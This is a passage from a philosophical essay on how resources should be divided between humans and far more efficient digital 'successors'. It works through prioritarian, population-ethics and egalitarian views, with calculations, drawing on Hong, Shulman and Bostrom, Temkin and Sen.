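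These shares also depend on there being one successor for every human. The ratio y/x is per head, so if there are 1,000 successors for every human, the human share falls from 50% to 0.1% at γ = 1, and from 96.9% to 3.1% at γ = 2. Humans could therefore have stronger individual claims and still receive very little of the total.

### The turning point at γ = 1

At γ = 1, the human share is the same whether successors are a thousand or a million times as efficient, because greater efficiency has two effects on a successor's claim that cancel out. She gets more well-being from each unit of resources, which strengthens her claim. She is also better off with whatever she already holds, which weakens her claim because her further gains have less weight.

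Suppose r becomes ten times as high, so that a successor's gains grow tenfold. At γ = 1/2, the weight of those gains falls to about a third, so her claim to resources becomes roughly three times as strong. At γ = 2, the weight falls to a hundredth, and her claim is only a tenth as strong as before. At γ = 1, the weight falls to a tenth, which cancels the increase in gains and leaves her claim unchanged. In that case, her contribution to total value is log(ry), which equals log r + log y. Since log r is the same however much she receives, it doesn't affect the best division.

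Above 1, an improvement in the successors' efficiency moves resources towards humans. Take γ = 2 and 100 units for each pair. When r rises from 1,000 to a million, the successor's holding drops from about 3 units to about 0.1, but her well-being rises from about 3,065 to about 99,900. The human's rises too, from 96.9 to 99.9. Both do better out of the change, and it is hard to see what the successor could complain about except that she might have done better still. (A γ of 1 or more also satisfies Amartya Sen's equity axiom here, by giving at least as much to whoever gets less well-being from any given amount.)

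### Adding a sufficiency floor

The formula contains no threshold, but a sufficientarian who accepts the shift objection might first set aside enough for every human and then use the formula to divide the rest. Humans would then get the larger of the threshold amount and the formula's amount, not the sum of the two, because the formula takes account of what they already have. If the formula alone would leave them below the threshold, they stay exactly at it, since every further unit has more value with the successors. If the formula alone would put them above the threshold, the threshold makes no difference.

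If γ = 1/2 and r = 1,000, the human share is 0.1%. The threshold amount is what all humans together need to have enough. If total resources are 100 times that amount, a 0.1% share is only a tenth of what humans need, so the floor gives them ten times what the formula would, and priority adds nothing. If total resources are a billion times the threshold amount, the same share is about a million times what humans need, and the floor is irrelevant. The formula starts to give humans more than the floor does when resources exceed about 1,000 times the threshold amount. At γ = 1, this happens when resources exceed twice the threshold amount.

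Accepting the prioritarian form of the shift objection does not by itself require giving humans more than enough. A prioritarian with a low γ, in a world that is rich but not extraordinarily rich, would give humans the same allocation as the maximiser would.

### Why a shift in weight cancels out

If reasons of priority weigh less above the threshold, as Shields's shift thesis allows, it is natural to expect that the size of the drop determines how strong the human claim is. Suppose that everything above the threshold has a tenth of the weight it would otherwise have. Once both humans and successors have enough, the condition for the best division becomes

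0.1 × x^(−γ) = 0.1 × r^(1−γ) × y^(−γ)

and the 0.1 cancels. A drop to a thousandth would cancel in the same way. The shift makes everybody's further gains less important compared with somebody else's escape from insufficiency, but it doesn't make a human's gains any less important compared with a successor's.

The drop does matter when only one of them has enough. If the human is below the threshold and the successor is above it, a drop to a tenth multiplies the human's relative weight by ten. That can be enough to get her the resources she needs to reach the threshold, but she loses this advantage once she reaches it.

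A shift could also change γ itself, which would affect the division. With a γ of 2 below the threshold and 1/2 above it, the human share at an r of 1,000 is 0.1%, provided this is enough to put humans above the threshold. With the values reversed, the share is 96.9%. Both views satisfy the shift thesis. Shields says his definition of sufficientarianism excludes only one way of distributing benefits above the threshold, which is to use the same principle as below it.

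In *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, Timmer (2021) argues more generally that a complete threshold view must specify the threshold's level, what makes the threshold valuable, and how to allocate benefits above and below it. Few views do all of this in detail.

### Limits to human gains

The calculation assumes that well-being rises in proportion to resources, which is surely false of humans and probably false of successors. If it instead takes four times the resources to double anyone's well-being, and successors still get r times as much well-being as humans from the same amount, the human share at γ = 1/2 and r = 1,000 rises from 0.1% to about 1%, because successors get diminishing returns from their much larger holdings. At γ = 1, the human share is still 50%.

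Human well-being might also stop rising altogether. If it stops once someone has 1,000 times the threshold amount, there is no prioritarian reason to provide more. With total resources a billion times the threshold amount, this limit is 0.0001% of all resources. Suppose well-being rises in proportion to resources up to the limit and is flat beyond it. At an r of 1,000, any γ above one third then leads to the same allocation, because the unrestricted formula would have given humans at least 1,000 times the threshold amount.

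This makes the disagreement about γ much less important in a very rich world than it appears from the table. People whose values of γ imply shares of 0.1% and 97% would both stop giving humans more once humans can benefit no further. They would still disagree if resources were scarcer, or if there were no limit to how much humans could benefit.

### Where well-being starts

A prioritarian also has to decide what level of wellbeing counts as zero, because the formula's weights depend on ratios between wellbeing levels, and moving the zero changes those ratios. A utilitarian doesn't need to decide this, since moving the zero doesn't change the size of any gain or loss.

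Suppose a human is at 100 and a successor at 10,000, with r at 1,000 and γ at 1. The successor is 100 times as well off, so the human's benefits have 100 times the weight. That is less than r, so the successor gets the spare unit. Now move the zero point to what used to be 95, which changes nobody's life. The human is then at 5 and the successor at 9,905, which is 1,981 times as high. That is more than r, so the human gets the unit.

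Adler and Treich describe the zero point as a point of absolute priority. As someone's well-being approaches it, benefits to her become infinitely more important than benefits to anyone better off, for any γ above 0. They suggest setting it at or below the lowest level anyone could have in the outcomes being compared, and so no higher than the consumption a person needs to stay alive. They add that this is disputable, because a very low zero point could imply strange ratios between other lives.

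A defender of humans could put the zero point at the sufficiency threshold. Humans at bare sufficiency would then have absolute priority, so some of the surplus would always go to them. With γ = 1/2, an r of 1,000 and resources 100 times the threshold amount, they would end up about 10% above the threshold instead of exactly at it. But the formula cannot rank outcomes in which anyone has negative well-being, as Adler and Treich point out, so it could not rank outcomes in which anyone has less than enough. It would also be a strange coincidence if the level at which people have enough for a good life were the level at which their claims to more became infinitely strong.

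The shape of the formula is another choice. Adler and Treich mention a prioritarian alternative, the negative exponential, under which each additional unit of well-being reduces the weight of the next by the same fraction. If the weight halves every 100 units, ten halvings reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. At an r of 1,000, the best division therefore leaves successors about 1,000 units of well-being above humans, however large the total is. If there are 100,000 units of resources for each pair, the human gets 99.9% of them. Many people would find this absurd, even though the formula can look quite moderate over small differences.

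### What value of γ is plausible

Neither philosophers nor economists agree on a value for γ. Parfit, whose 1991 lecture started most of the philosophical discussion of prioritarianism, thought people must simply use their judgement about how much priority to give. Adler and Norheim consider this flexibility an advantage because it lets prioritarians choose whatever degree of priority they find reasonable.

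Adler and Treich treat the choice of γ as an ethical one, and refer to thought experiments that could help someone make it and to empirical studies of how averse people are to inequality. They also warn against confusing γ with aversion to risk, which economists represent with a formula of the same shape and can estimate from people's choices. Aversion to risk concerns how a person feels about gambling with her own consumption, while γ concerns how much one person's good matters compared with another's, so a measured aversion to risk can't simply be used as γ. The studies of inequality are more relevant, but people who have sensible views about ordinary differences in income or health may have no reliable views about a being a thousand times as efficient as they are.

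Thomas Nagel's family case gives some idea of how much priority an ordinary judgement implies. He imagined having one healthy child and one with a serious health condition, and having to choose between the city, where the ill child could get treatment, and a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Adler and Norheim report the numbers Parfit later gave the case, with the healthy child at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the ill child at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The healthy child would therefore gain five times as much from the suburb as the ill child would lose.

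On those numbers, the standard formula favours the city only if γ is at least about 1.9. Applied to humans and an equal number of successors at an r of 1,000, a γ of 1.9 gives humans about 96% of all resources. Many parents might choose the city but not accept that division. They could have other reasons for their choice, such as a dislike of inequality between siblings, and Nagel called the choice egalitarian. The γ needed to favour the city also depends on the zero point. If zero were at 8 on Parfit's scale, the ill child would be at 1 in the suburb and 2 in the city, and a γ of about 0.7 would be enough. In the calculation behind the table, that value gives humans about 5%. So an apparently clear judgement about two children doesn't settle whether γ is above or below the turning point.

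We can also test a value of γ by what it implies about extreme losses and gains. Suppose a human and a successor are both at 100. At γ = 2, the human's fall from 100 to 50 would be as bad as an infinite gain for the successor would be good, so no benefit to the successor could justify taking the human even slightly below 50. At γ = 1/2, the successor's rise from 100 to 400 would make up for the human losing everything, down to the zero point.

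Both of these are hard to accept. The first problem arises for every γ above 1 and the second for every γ below 1, with different numbers. At γ = 1, halving the human's well-being is exactly as bad as doubling the successor's is good. A large enough gain can outweigh any loss that leaves the human above zero, but no finite gain can outweigh a loss that takes her to zero. This is some reason to prefer a value near 1, although the formula still gives up half of the achievable well-being when r is 1,000.

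The abstract of Oxford University's *Should welfare equality be a global priority?* (2021), a Parfit Memorial Lecture, describes two generations that would otherwise be equally well off. The near-future one could bring enormous benefits to the far-future one at a slight loss to itself. The lecturer expects most people to think this would be an improvement, at least if the near-future generation would still have a high standard of living. But theorems the lecturer proved with Jake Nebel show that prioritarians and egalitarians who accept such verdicts have to give up something else.

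A prioritarian's judgements about small differences in well-being limit what she can consistently believe about large ones. Suppose she would always refuse to take half a unit from one of two equally well-off people to give the other a whole unit, no matter how well off they both were. The unit gained must then matter less than the half-unit lost. That half-unit is the upper half of the last unit the loser had, so it matters at most half as much as the whole of it. Each unit therefore matters less than half as much as the one before. Added together, all the units either person could gain above their present level matter less than the last unit they already have. The prioritarian would have to refuse to take one unit from one person even to give the other a billion.

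The standard formula avoids this by permitting more small trades as people become better off. At γ = 1, the half-unit trade counts as an improvement whenever both people start above 1 unit. Someone who thinks the trade is unfair even between two people with excellent lives can't use this formula to express her view, and a prioritarian formula that does express it won't let enormous benefits outweigh small losses. A strong feeling about small inequalities is therefore a poor guide to choosing γ for humans beside successors.

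Even if everyone settled on a γ of roughly 1, the human share would be very sensitive to the exact value. With equal numbers and an r of 1,000, humans get about 32% of the resources if γ is 0.9 and about 65% if it is 1.1. At an r of a million, the shares are about 18% and 78%.

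## When the resources could create new successors instead

If the numbers of humans and successors are fixed, a spare unit of resources can only make someone who already exists better off. If the numbers can change, the unit could create new successors instead. In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) gives a case in which the resources for one happy human could sustain ten successors, each with 100 times the human's well-being. The efficiency ratio is still 1,000, but it is now the product of the number of lives (10) and the well-being of each relative to the human's (100).

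Hong asks whether replacing the human with the ten successors would make the world better. He calls the principle that it always would "beneficent replacement". If a world's resources support 100 happy humans and they are replaced one at a time, the principle implies that each replacement makes the world better. The final world, with 1,000 successors and no humans, would then be better than all the others.

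On most theories of what makes a population better, every step is an improvement. On the total view, each swap removes 1 unit of well-being and adds 1,000. Average well-being also rises in Hong's sequence, where nobody is above 100. But the principle doesn't hold for every population on the average view, because ten newcomers at 100 could lower the average in a world that also contained a being at 10,000. A prioritarian who values a life at the square root of its well-being counts the human as 1 and each successor as 10, so each swap replaces a value of 1 with a value of 100. Hong also considers a view on which well-being above the best human level adds no moral value, but even on that view, ten lives at that level are better than one.

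A critical-level utilitarian counts a life as an improvement only if its well-being is above some level, c, and values it at its well-being minus c. Ten successors with a well-being of 100 each still have more total value than one human with a well-being of 1 unless c is at least 111, and at that level every one of these lives counts as making the world worse.

Some philosophers accept the conclusion. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humans should engineer their own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives. Hong assumes that sacrificing humanity to a utility monster would be wrong, and looks for a theory that implies this. But Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters*, suggests that intuitions about the monster may reverse if it starts out suffering terribly. His variation strengthens the case for helping successors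 who exist and are badly off, though it does much less for the case for creating new ones, since successors who don't yet exist aren't suffering.

### A human who already has enough

Beneficent replacement concerns whether a human should exist at all. A human who already exists and has enough is asking for less if he wants some of the surplus, but he faces the same difficulty.

Suppose he is exactly at the threshold, and call his level 1. A spare unit of resources could raise him to 2 or sustain ten new successors at 100. Let f(w) be the moral value of a life at level w. For a prioritarian, f is increasing and concave: it rises with well-being, but each further unit of well-being adds no more than the last. Assume that f(0) = 0 and that new lives count, so creating someone at level w adds f(w) to the value of the world.

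The human's second unit adds f(2) − f(1). Because f is concave, this is at most f(1), the amount his first unit added. The ten successors add 10 × f(100), which is at least 10 × f(1) because f is increasing. So creating the successors is at least ten times as good as giving the human the unit, whatever the exact shape of f.

The table compares this option with some other uses of the same unit of resources, first under total utilitarianism and then under two prioritarian functions. Each figure is the value the option adds.

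| Use of the spare unit | f(w) = w | f(w) = √w | f(w) = ln(1+w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the human from 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Create another human at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Raise ten existing successors from 100 to 200 | 1,000 | 41 | 6.9 |
| Create one successor at 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 6.9 |
| Create ten successors at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 46 |
| Create 1,000 successors at 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 693 |

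In a fixed population, giving more priority to the worse off could move resources towards humans without limit, but here it can't, because it lowers the value of a human's second unit compared with a new person's first. Even creating another human at bare sufficiency would be better than giving an existing human that second unit. Holtug notes more generally that prioritarianism seems to favour creating a person at some positive level over giving the same number of units to someone already above zero, which makes it more demanding than total utilitarianism. He still thinks prioritarianism is more plausible overall. Existing successors lose out as well. With the square root, raising ten of them from 100 to 200 is less than half as good as creating ten more at 100.

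The condition that f(0) = 0 means that adding a life at level zero makes the world neither better nor worse. The standard prioritarian formula, with its exponent γ, meets this condition when γ is below 1 but not when γ is 1 or more. At γ = 2, it values a life at level w at −1/w. Ten successors at 100 then add −0.1 and the human's second unit adds 0.5, so the formula favors the human. It does so only because it counts every additional life as bad, however happy, which implies that an empty world would be best. Adding a constant to the value of each life can avoid this implication. If the constant makes a life at the human's own level of 1 neutral, the ten successors add 9.9. For the formula to favor the human, the neutral level would have to be about 17 times his own.

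One could also deny that new lives count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes priority as applying to gains and losses "affecting those at lower levels of well-being". Someone who doesn't exist is arguably not at any level, so a prioritarian can accept this description without deciding whether creating her is a gain.

### One successor or many

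The options in the last three rows of the table each produce 1,000 units of well-being, but both prioritarian functions rank the thousand modest lives far above the single superb one. Once new lives count, the human claim is therefore so weak more because adding lives takes few resources than because any of those lives might contain superhuman bliss.

Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, complains that Shulman and Bostrom conflate individual efficiency with numbers. Their super-beneficiaries are supposed to be efficient individuals, but the first route they list is fast copying. Mathers replies that if digital minds greatly outnumber humans, they will probably produce most of the world's well-being, but this is no evidence that they are more efficient than humans, either individually or as a group. A billion copies that each use as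 many resources as a human and live about as well have an r of 1.

Whether successors' efficiency comes from their numbers or the quality of their lives matters to people who doubt that many small benefits can together outweigh a larger claim. If one existing successor would gain 1,000 units from a resource and a human would gain 1, the successor has the stronger claim even when the two are compared alone. If 1,000 existing successors would gain 1 unit each, none has a stronger claim than the human, and their claims outweigh the human's only if they are added together. In Hong's case, numbers contribute a factor of ten and quality a factor of 100. Refusing to add up claims would therefore remove only the factor of ten, and each successor would still have far more at stake than the human.

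### Beings who do not exist yet

A more direct defence of the human is that nobody is worse off if the successors never exist. Jan Narveson's 1973 slogan is that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. On a strict person-affecting view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody. Raising the human from 1 to 2 is better for him, but creating ten successors is not better for anyone, since they would not otherwise exist to miss out. On this view, he should get the unit.

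The strict view has implications that are hard to accept. Hong illustrates this with a choice derived from Parfit between conserving and exploiting the environment. If the present generation conserves, both it and a future population have a welfare level of 100. If it exploits, it has a level of 110 and a different future population has a level of 50. No future person is worse off under exploitation, since the people at 50 would not otherwise exist, so the strict view gives no grounds for calling exploitation worse. Shulman and Bostrom similarly object that the view would leave people with no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

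Hong adds a problem about comparing populations. Suppose a world with a certain successor in it and a world without her are equally good. Now suppose she were 100 times as well off, at no cost to anyone. That is surely an improvement, so the world with her should now be better than the world without her. But the strict view allows this only if it is better for someone who exists in the world without her, and it isn't. Hong concludes that defenders of the strict view have to call such worlds incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. If the human's extra unit and the ten new lives are also incomparable, even the strict view doesn't imply that he should get the unit.

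Mathers thinks Shulman and Bostrom dismiss this family of views too quickly. Someone can hold that creating happy people is neutral without holding that an act is good only if it makes some particular person better off. The climate objection refutes only the second claim. This seems right, so a version of the human's defence is still available, but anyone who relies on it needs to explain why the quality of future lives matters when their number does not.

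Shulman and Bostrom mention a milder view that gives extra weight to people who already exist without giving them absolute precedence. On the figures in the table, the human's gain would have to count for about 240 times its ordinary value with the square root, and about 114 times with the logarithm, to outweigh ten new successors. Ordinary partiality towards existing people gives them far less extra weight than that.

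Shulman and Bostrom describe some views that are neutral about creating happy lives for their own sake but still require keeping the future's total well-being above zero. If the future will contain a great deal of misery, these views could require creating many happy successors to offset it.

### The protection lapses

Even on the strict view, the human's objection becomes much weaker once somebody creates the successors. Shulman and Bostrom note that the complications from person-affecting principles "drop away" once super-beneficiaries exist. Suppose a company makes ten of them for commercial reasons. The next spare unit could raise them all from 100 to 200, and because they now exist, the strict view counts that benefit. With the square root, it is worth 41 in total, against 0.41 for the human.

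This gives humans a reason to object early. Shulman and Bostrom cite Nicholas Agar's argument that humans have moral reason to oppose creating "posthumans" because posthumans might have stronger claims than humans do. Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, uses an anti-natalist argument to conclude that, all things considered, we are obliged not to create superbeneficiaries. But neither argument covers how to divide a surplus if people create successors anyway. Shulman and Bostrom regard that as the harder part of any compromise, because terms that appeal to everyone beforehand must also be morally permissible to enforce afterwards.

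The protection also doesn't extend to future humans. A person-affecting view gives special standing to people who exist now. Humans who will be born a century from now are possible people too, and nobody would be worse off if successors existed in their place. As Hong says, such a view gives no reason to create a human instead of a successor. It could secure part of the surplus for people alive today and still be neutral about whether another human generation exists to inherit it.

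### Priority for groups

Hong's own solution is to apply priority to groups. Under group prioritarianism, what declines is the value of a further unit of well-being as the total well-being of the recipient's group rises. With one group of humans and one of successors, the value of the world is

O = g(total human well-being) + g(total successor well-being)

where g is increasing and concave. Each new successor adds to a total that is already enormous, so her life contributes less and less. At some point, keeping one more human is better than adding ten more successors, and beneficent replacement fails.

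Hong takes the square root for g, sets r at 1,000, and divides 100% of resources so that humans get x and successors get 100 − x. The aim is to make

√x + √(1,000 × (100 − x))

as large as possible. The best x is about 0.1%. If r is 10,000, it is about 0.01%, which Hong finds striking because Shulman and Bostrom had suggested the same figure. It is probably a coincidence, since they did not derive their figure from a theory. With the natural logarithm for g, the split is even at any r.

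Ordinary prioritarianism gives these same shares when there is exactly one successor per human, but on Hong's view the shares do not depend on the number of successors. With a logarithmic g, humans keep their 50% however many successors there are, so successors gain no advantage from being easy to copy.

How far the view protects humans still depends on g and on how many resources the world has. If all resources together could support eight billion humans, 0.1% would support about eight million. In Hong's original sequence, the world has resources for 100 humans, so 0.1% would support a tenth of one human. Under the square root, replacing all 100 is then better, since a world with no humans scores 316.2, compared with 315.6 if one is left. Keeping the last human is better only if there are resources for more than 250 humans.

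To show that the idea has appeal apart from AI, Hong describes two equally well-off and equally qualified job applicants, one from a historically marginalised group, and suggests that hiring that person may do more good. He also imagines a choice between a preserve where 100 polar bears could each live at 5 units of well-being a year and a shopping mall that would give 1,000 humans 1 unit each. Many people would save the bears, although the mall produces twice as much well-being. People who have these reactions usually explain them by justice or the value of biodiversity. Hong's explanation is more unified, but whether it is better depends on whether groups have welfare that matters beyond that of their members, which the examples don't establish.

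### What counts as a group

Group prioritarianism becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a group, and something like utilitarianism if everyone belongs to a single group. Between these extremes, the human share varies with the number of groups. With a logarithmic g, every group gets the same share, so humans would get 50% beside one group of successors and 1% beside 99 groups.

As a rough guide, Hong says that a division into groups matters morally when it helps to explain large differences in well-being, as the division between humans and successors easily does. He doesn't treat this as a necessary condition, since Cantonese speakers in China may deserve some priority as a minority even if they live as well as everyone else. He doesn't offer a full theory, but he thinks judgements about distribution can settle which groups count. He compares this to David Lewis's use of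 judgements about counterfactuals to settle which similarities between possible worlds count in his account of counterfactuals. Hong therefore dismisses gerrymandered groups, such as all the people with exactly Bob's level of well-being, because nobody thinks that belonging to such a group is a reason to receive anything.

That is a reasonable way to rule out silly groups. But it makes the theory much less useful for deciding how much humans should get, because we must already have views about fair division to tell whether successors form one group or 99. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's, so the higher number can't be dismissed as gerrymandering.

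### Worlds that cannot be compared

Hong also needs to keep the invention of new groups from counting as an improvement. Suppose a population has 1,000 units of well-being and counts as one group. Its value is the square root of 1,000, or about 31.6. Its rulers then begin to oppress bald people, which creates two groups, one with 500 units and the other with 490. Total well-being has fallen, but the value, now the sum of the two square roots, has risen to about 44.5. Hong calls this result ridiculous and blocks it with the strong group-affecting principle, under which populations that contain different groups are incomparable.

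Hong admits that the principle has unpleasant consequences, including that creating a group through oppression doesn't make the world worse. The principle also makes a world with only humans incomparable to one that humans share with successors, even if sharing leaves humans with only 0.1% of the resources they would otherwise have had. He welcomes the implication that there is no reason to create successors, but the principle also implies that creating them would not make the world worse, so the theory provides no objection to it either.

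The principle does better once successors exist. Humans already exist, so every future that people can still choose includes the human group, even one in which it dies out. A future in which humans and successors live together therefore contains the same groups as one in which successors replace humans, and Hong can compare the two. If g is concave enough and resources are plentiful enough, extinction is worse. This is an advantage over person-affecting views, under which humans lose their protection at this point.

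But the comparison fails again if each batch of ten successors is a new group, because every replacement then produces a population with different groups. Hong replies that nobody could really do this, because they would have to treat each batch in a completely different way socially. That reply may underestimate engineers who can design minds from scratch. If developers can build successors as unlike one another as Shulman and Bostrom expect, they could perhaps replace humanity without the outcome counting as worse under Hong's theory.

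One could weaken the principle so that benefits to existing groups are only one consideration among several. Hong rejects this because the successors' much larger total well-being could then outweigh the loss of humanity. He says he adopts the strong version "in the interests of humanity". That motive is understandable, but it gives people who don't already share his conclusion little reason to accept the principle.

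### Neglecting the masses, and ancient Egypt

The most worrying case Hong raises against his own view involves two groups. The Few are a handful of extremely well-off royals, and the Masses are an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. A rare resource could either double the well-being of everyone in the Masses or create one more royal whose life is just okay. Because the Masses are so numerous, their total well-being exceeds that of the Few, so a sufficiently concave g favours creating the new royal.

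Hong doesn't say how concave g must be for his case to work, but the square root and logarithm he uses elsewhere aren't concave enough. With the logarithm, doubling any group's well-being adds about 0.69, however large the group is, and a new royal could match this only by having as much well-being as all the existing royals combined. The case requires a function that levels off faster, such as −1/w. Suppose there are five royals at 1,000 each, a possible sixth at 10, and a billion people in the Masses at 0.1 each. Under −1/w, creating the sixth royal is about 80 times as good as doubling the well-being of everyone in the Masses. Functions of this type are also the ones that would give humans more than half of all resources beside successors, so a defender of humanity who wants more than an even split has to accept Hong's case in full. A milder version holds with the logarithm, under which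 creating the sixth royal is better than raising the well-being of everyone in the Masses by a tenth of a percent.

Hong offers two replies. One is to change how a group's welfare is added up. On Thomas Hurka's variable value view, extra lives count for a lot in a small population but very little in a large one, where average well-being matters more. A huge number of poor lives would then no longer make the Masses the better-off group. The other reply is to accept the verdict. Humans are the Few compared with insects, so always favouring the Masses might require giving everything to insects, while always favouring the Few would mean giving everything to successors. Hong thinks his theory is a reasonable middle ground.

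Hong also has to answer a version of Parfit's complaint that, on the average view, whether to have children depends on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. On Hong's view, whether a chocolate bar should go to an Egyptian or to an equally well-off non-Egyptian can depend on whether ancient Egypt had a golden age. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, a *Utilitas* article, explains that the simplest way to avoid all such objections is full separability, on which the lives of people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. With some other plausible assumptions, separability leads back to the additive theories, including total utilitarianism and prioritarianism, on which creating ten new successors is better than giving the human a second unit.

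Hong considers sensitivity to history a strength, because it explains why a group might still be owed reparations after its members have caught up. But humans have thousands of years of accumulated well-being, and a new group of successors has none. If past well-being counts, the successors would be the disadvantaged group at first, and humans would gain priority only after the successors overtook humanity's historical total.

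A human who wants more than enough also faces competition within his own group. Hong measures human well-being by its simple total, at least initially, so raising one human from 1 to 2 is no better than creating another human at 1. If the group instead gives priority to its worse-off members, which Hong allows, creating the new human is better. Humanity's share could therefore all go to creating more people at bare sufficiency, and the existing human would lose his second unit to possible humans instead of possible successors.

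## Equality between humans and successors who live far better

Suppose a human who has enough is at a welfare level of 100 and a successor is at 10,000. The successor then becomes ten times as well off, while the human stays at 100. A prioritarian thinks the world has simply improved, and values a further benefit to the human as much as before. An egalitarian agrees that the change is good for the successor but thinks it is also bad in one way, because the human has fallen further behind. The egalitarian form of the shift objection is a complaint about having less than others, so it applies however well off humans are.

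Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, treats this as a complaint about comparative fairness, meaning how people fare relative to one another. He objects to a gap only when those who are worse off neither chose nor deserve to be. His example is two daughters, Andrea and Becky, who are both among the most fortunate people who have ever lived. Andrea is slightly better off in every way and finds a $20 bill on each weekly walk, while Becky never finds one. If Temkin saw a bill on the path, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed, then let Becky find it. He thinks Becky's bad luck in being behind is reason enough to do this, though he feels no compassion for her because her life lacks nothing important.

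A prioritarian would also favour Becky, so Temkin adds millions of other people to the case. In one version both sisters are far better off than everyone else, and in another they are far worse off, though their own lives are the same in both. A prioritarian would think Becky's finding the money equally valuable in both versions. Temkin thinks it matters more when she is worse off than everyone else, as humans would be beside successors, however good human lives were.

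It also matters how the gap arose. Temkin sees nothing unfair in parents or citizens freely making sacrifices so that their descendants will be better off than they are. For the same reason, humans who knowingly created successors to live better than themselves might have no complaint. But most humans would probably have little say in that decision, and those born afterwards would have none.

### Levelling down

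Inequality disappears if the better off lose everything that puts them ahead, even if nobody else gains. According to the levelling-down objection, this is not an improvement in any respect, so equality has no value in itself. Successors make the objection more vivid because they have so much to lose. If a human is at 100 and a successor at 100,000, an egalitarian has to say that destroying 99,900 units of the successor's well-being would make things better in one respect.

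Temkin accepts this. He says any reasonable egalitarian cares about things besides equality, so she can think the destruction would be fairer but still a catastrophe. He argues that the objection is persuasive largely because of a principle he calls the Slogan, on which one situation can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. His counterexample is a world where vicious sinners live better than saints. Most people think this is worse in one respect than a world where everyone gets what they deserve, even if the saints are no better off there. *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* (2005) defends the Slogan and denies that it conflicts with values such as freedom and rights. Temkin's example is good evidence that something can be bad without being bad for anyone, but someone could accept this about desert and still deny it about equality.

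Prioritarians often say that their view avoids the objection, since they see nothing good in a loss that benefits nobody. But Temkin presents Ingmar Persson's argument that priority is an impersonal value too. A prioritarian who would rather give 1 unit to a human than 2 to a successor thinks the smaller benefit makes the world better than the larger one would, although it does less good for the individual who receives it. If values have to consist in what is good for individuals, it is hard to see where this extra value comes from.

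Vandamme notes in *Why not More Equality?* that egalitarians who say levelling down would be just but is outweighed by other values risk losing a principle that guides action. This is a practical problem for humans because a complaint that is always outweighed never gets them any resources.

To see how much weight equality would need, suppose an egalitarian adds up the well-being of a human and a successor and subtracts e for every unit of the gap between them. Giving the human a spare unit of resources adds 1 and narrows the gap by 1, so it is worth 1 + e. Giving it to the successor adds r but also widens the gap by r, so it is worth

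r × (1 − e)

When r is 1,000, the human gets the unit only if e is above 999/1,001, or about 0.998. But if e is above 1, the wider gap outweighs the successor's gain, and destroying that gain would make the world better overall. So unless e is between 0.998 and 1, this egalitarian must either give the unit to the successor or endorse levelling down, all things considered.

An egalitarian can more easily favour the human if she cares about the ratio between their levels of well-being. When a successor is 1,000 times as well off, raising the human by one unit reduces the ratio about 1,000 times as much as lowering the successor by one unit. The human then gets the spare unit if the wider ratio cancels just over half the value of the successor's gain, and the egalitarian can accept that without coming close to endorsing levelling down. Temkin thinks inequality has many aspects and doesn't claim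 that a single measure captures them all.

### What should be equal

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen set the terms of another dispute among egalitarians, about what people should have equal amounts of. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, points out that utilitarians also claim to treat people equally, because they give equal weight to equal benefits. If everyone turned resources into well-being in the same way, with diminishing returns, the utilitarian rule would also make people equally well off, which Sen calls "egalitarianism by serendipity". When people differ, the rule favours those who turn resources into well-being more efficiently, whereas making people equally well off favours the less efficient.

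Shulman and Bostrom describe how the first of these effects would apply to a universal basic income. If the government counted equal benefits equally when allocating the money, most of it would go to digital minds with low costs of living, because the amount that would keep a human alive for a day could keep one of them alive for a year.

Equalising well-being has the opposite effect. At an r of 1,000, each human needs 1,000 times as much as a successor to be equally well off, so humans get 99.9% of all resources if the groups are the same size. Equal resources would give them half. These are the human shares when successors are more numerous:

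| What each individual has equally | 1 successor per human | 1,000 per human | 1,000,000 per human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Resources | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

Suppose one human and one successor share 100 units of resources, and the successor gets 1,000 times as much well-being from each unit. Moving from equal resources to equal well-being raises the human's well-being from 50 to 99.9 and lowers the successor's from 50,000 to 99.9. The human gains something, so this isn't strictly levelling down, but the successor loses 1,000 units of well-being for each unit the human gains.

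Equal resources can also leave humans without enough. Suppose a basic income could pay every human ten times what she needs to live on, and then 1,000 successors per human start to draw the same stipend. Each human now gets about 1% of what she needs, while a successor whose needs are a thousandth of a human's gets about ten times what it needs. The human cannot complain that resources are unequal, but she has a very strong complaint under the positive thesis.

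Leximin makes the worst off as well off as possible, then the second worst off, and so on, which here leads to equal well-being. Sen objects that it takes no account of how much other people lose. It ranks a world where two people have well-being levels of 3 and 2 above one where they have 4 and 1, and also above one where they have 10 and 1. It also takes no account of how many people lose.

A defender of humans might limit the rule so that a human takes priority over any one successor but not necessarily over several. Sen proved that, given two standard assumptions, the limited rule implies the full one. Roughly, this is because trades with single successors add up. Under the limited rule, it is better to take 1,000 units from one successor to give a human a millionth of a unit, provided that the successor remains better off than the human. The same is true of the next successor. After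 a million such trades, the human has gained one unit and a million successors have lost 1,000 each.

Measures other than well-being give humans less. John Rawls proposed comparing people's shares of primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, and r doesn't affect those shares. Sen replies that this overlooks what people can do with their goods. He prefers to equalise basic capabilities, such as being able to move about, nourish oneself and take part in the life of the community. Humans who have enough presumably have these already. A successor's greater happiness doesn't give it more of them, so humans and successors could be equal in basic capabilities even if humans got none of the surplus.

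### A disability or an expensive taste

Sen imagines a disabled man who gets half as much well-being from any given income as another man, a "pleasure-wizard". A utilitarian dividing a fixed sum between them would give the disabled man less. He would then be worse off both because he had less money and because he got less out of it.

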